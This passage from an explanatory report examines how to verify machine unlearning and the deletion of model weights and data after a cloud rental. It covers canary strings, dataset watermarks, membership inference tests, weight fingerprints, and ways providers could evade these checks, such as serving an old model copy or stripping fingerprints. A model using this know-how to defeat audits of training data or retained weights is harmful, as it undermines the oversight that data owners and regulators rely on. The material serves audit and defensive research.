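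The evidence is weaker for language models. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) evaluates eleven unlearning methods by four criteria: the model should lose the unwanted material and keep its other abilities, an outsider should not be able to tell which data the developer removed, and the developer should be able to demonstrate the removal. No method met all four.

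The demonstration compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same answer. A large drop in probability for the removed data, with little change for everything else, counts as evidence of unlearning. The developer does the calculation itself, so an outsider has to trust its numbers or obtain both models.

Tiwary and colleagues also propose a remedy that improves most of the scores. In their system, the original model drafts every answer, and the software rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. A developer using this system would have to keep the original model running for as long as it offered the service. The system may be a sensible way to stop a chatbot repeating private data, but it would not satisfy a regulator that wanted the original weights destroyed. Zhou and colleagues' test has a milder form of the same problem, since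 the verifier has to finish the comparison before anyone deletes the old model.

### Where the comparison with deletion breaks down

| | Checking unlearning | Checking deletion after a cloud rental |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go | The influence of some data on a model | Stored weights or data |
| What remains to examine | A working model | Erased or reused storage, or nothing |
| Who has to convince the verifier | A developer that runs the model | A custodian that never needs to run it |
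| What the check leaves untouched | The dataset, which may still be on a drive | The weights of any model trained on a deleted dataset |
| What happens if someone kept an old copy | The new model can still pass | The erased drive can still pass |

Suppose a novelist wants a book removed from an AI developer's training dataset. The developer retrains its model without the novel and supplies a flawless proof that it did so. The novel could still be on hundreds of local drives in the rented cluster where the first training run took place, because the unlearning procedure doesn't erase those drives. If the provider wiped every copy of the dataset but the developer did nothing, the book would be gone from storage but the model would be unchanged. To confirm both outcomes, the novelist needs one check on the model and another on the storage. Deleting the whole model would also remove the book's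 influence, but even if a court ordered this, someone would still have to check that every copy of the weights was gone.

Who holds the data matters just as much. A developer normally earns money by letting people use its model, so a verifier can query the model. A cloud provider can copy a departed customer's weights to a drive and store it offline for five years. During that time the verifier has no service to query, and the provider's other services behave exactly as they would if it had deleted the weights.

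Verifying unlearning and verifying deletion overlap when a developer keeps a copy of the old model, and both fail if that copy is only stored. Weng and colleagues warn that a developer could unlearn data from one copy of a model and keep answering users with another. Their enclave is meant to catch this by showing which model produced each answer. But if the developer only stored the old model, as with the forgotten backup on drive B, every answer would come from the new one and the proof would still be valid.

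### Planted records in a dataset

Methods for verifying unlearning can still help recognise data after someone has used it. A provider that keeps a customer's dataset may eventually train a model on it, and that model may show signs of that training.

A test is convincing only if its rate of false accusations is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary tests cannot establish that rate. To estimate it, the accuser would have to know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data. Nobody outside the company can find this out for a large commercial model, and training a second one without the data would cost too much.

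Randomly chosen markers, often called canaries, avoid the problem. The owner picks one string at random from a large set and puts it in the data. Later, the owner ranks the possible strings by how likely the suspect model finds them. If the model never learned from the marked data, the chosen string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the owner will count as a match. With a random nine-digit number, N is a billion. If the owner accepts only the top 1,000 places, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million, whatever the model is and however its developer trained it.

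A customer could add a different set of random strings to the dataset copy it uploads to each cloud provider, and give the verifier a sealed list of the strings beforehand. A match would then also indicate which provider's copy was the source. The customer's own model, trained on that copy, may have learned the strings too, so they might reveal retained weights as well as a retained dataset.

Ranking requires a service that reveals probabilities, which many commercial services do not. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) also requires them, because it compares the probabilities for planted records with those for similar records that the owner never released. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) needs only the text of the model's answers. The owner uses a secret key to watermark the dataset, making some word choices slightly more common than others. A model fine-tuned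 on the dataset picks up the same pattern, mainly where its next word is least predictable, so the owner tests for the pattern there.

Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept a kind of proof that needs no preparation. A model has a negligible chance of reproducing a long passage of the data unless it learned from that passage. This proof would suit a rights holder whose books somebody uploaded without permission, and who had no chance to plant anything in them first.

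### Membership tests without planted records

A membership test looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, such as the model assigning an unusually high probability to its wording. Researchers often measure these tests by AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a text the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

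The ordinary tests barely work on the data used for a language model's main training. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six of them on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none scored significantly above 0.5. To make the comparison fair, they compared texts that a partly trained model had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled dataset.

Earlier tests had produced better results partly because they compared poorly matched texts. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. Wang and colleagues describe a simple classifier that, without testing any model, identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It relied only on differences in subject matter and vocabulary.

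Stronger membership tests can succeed on this kind of data, but they require many reference models trained with and without the disputed text. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor examining a single deployed model can't train those reference models.

Fine-tuning leaves clearer signs because the model learns from much less data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on GPT-2, a small, old model, after full fine-tuning. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test identified 39 to 83 per cent of the training texts, depending on the collection. On two larger models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the average AUC fell to 0.86.

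A membership test might therefore detect that a provider had fine-tuned a model on a customer's retained chat logs. If the provider instead mixed those logs into trillions of other tokens and trained a new model from scratch, the test would probably miss them, and the customer would have to rely on any markers it had planted in the logs.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A provider that keeps the weights can use them without further training. It would probably disguise the model first by quantising it, fine-tuning it or giving it a new name and personality. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies the model despite such changes.

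If the verifier can obtain the suspect's files, perhaps through a court, it can compare the weights directly. Otherwise it has to work from the model's answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) edits one layer of the model so that the pattern of its answers to certain ordinary-looking questions encodes the owner's signature. The owner can later recover the signature by asking those questions.

Planted fingerprints can survive changes to a model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they remained effective after quantisation, and in most of the models tested they survived fine-tuning on two other datasets almost perfectly. However, a provider that knew about a fingerprint might use methods more likely to remove it than ordinary fine-tuning.

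Distillation is harder to trace because the new model may contain none of the original weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often depend on a watermark placed in the original model beforehand, which the new model learns by imitating the original's answers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could recognise distilled models and LoRA variants from the text they produced, without relying on a planted watermark. Recognition became less reliable as the wording and other surface features changed, but a substantial signal remained.

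A match with a distilled model is poor evidence against a cloud provider, because anyone who can query the customer's public service can collect its answers and train on them. A match with a quantised or fine-tuned version is much more incriminating, because whoever serves it must have had the weights at some point. As with datasets, the customer could fingerprint each provider's copy by serving slightly different weights from each cloud.

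### What a positive or negative result is worth

A reliable match shows that a copy of the customer's weights or data went somewhere it should not have, but not who took it. An intruder may have stolen the weights during the rental, in which case the provider could have deleted its own copies as promised. A match could still give a court or regulator the grounds it needs to demand records, question staff and search premises.

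A negative result from a fingerprint test is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a provider kept the weights and, if it did, a one-in-ten chance that it is using them in a service the regulator can query. Suppose also that the test recognises 95 per cent of such services and gives a false alarm for one in a thousand others. With these invented figures, a positive result raises the probability that the provider kept a copy from 5 to about 83 per cent, if the regulator can rule out theft and other leaks. A negative result lowers it only to about 4.5 per cent.

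A more accurate test would hardly change the second figure, because even a perfect test would miss the nine in ten dishonest providers that keep the weights in storage or use them only inside the company. The regulator would learn more from access to the provider's internal models, since one of them might be a copy that writes code or generates training data for the provider's products.

These tools therefore work best as a deterrent. A provider that suspects the weights carry a fingerprint risks detection every time it offers them to the public, which makes a hidden copy less valuable. For this to work, the customer has to plant its marks before uploading anything, and the verifier has to keep testing new services for years after the rental ends, since the provider can choose when to start using the copy.
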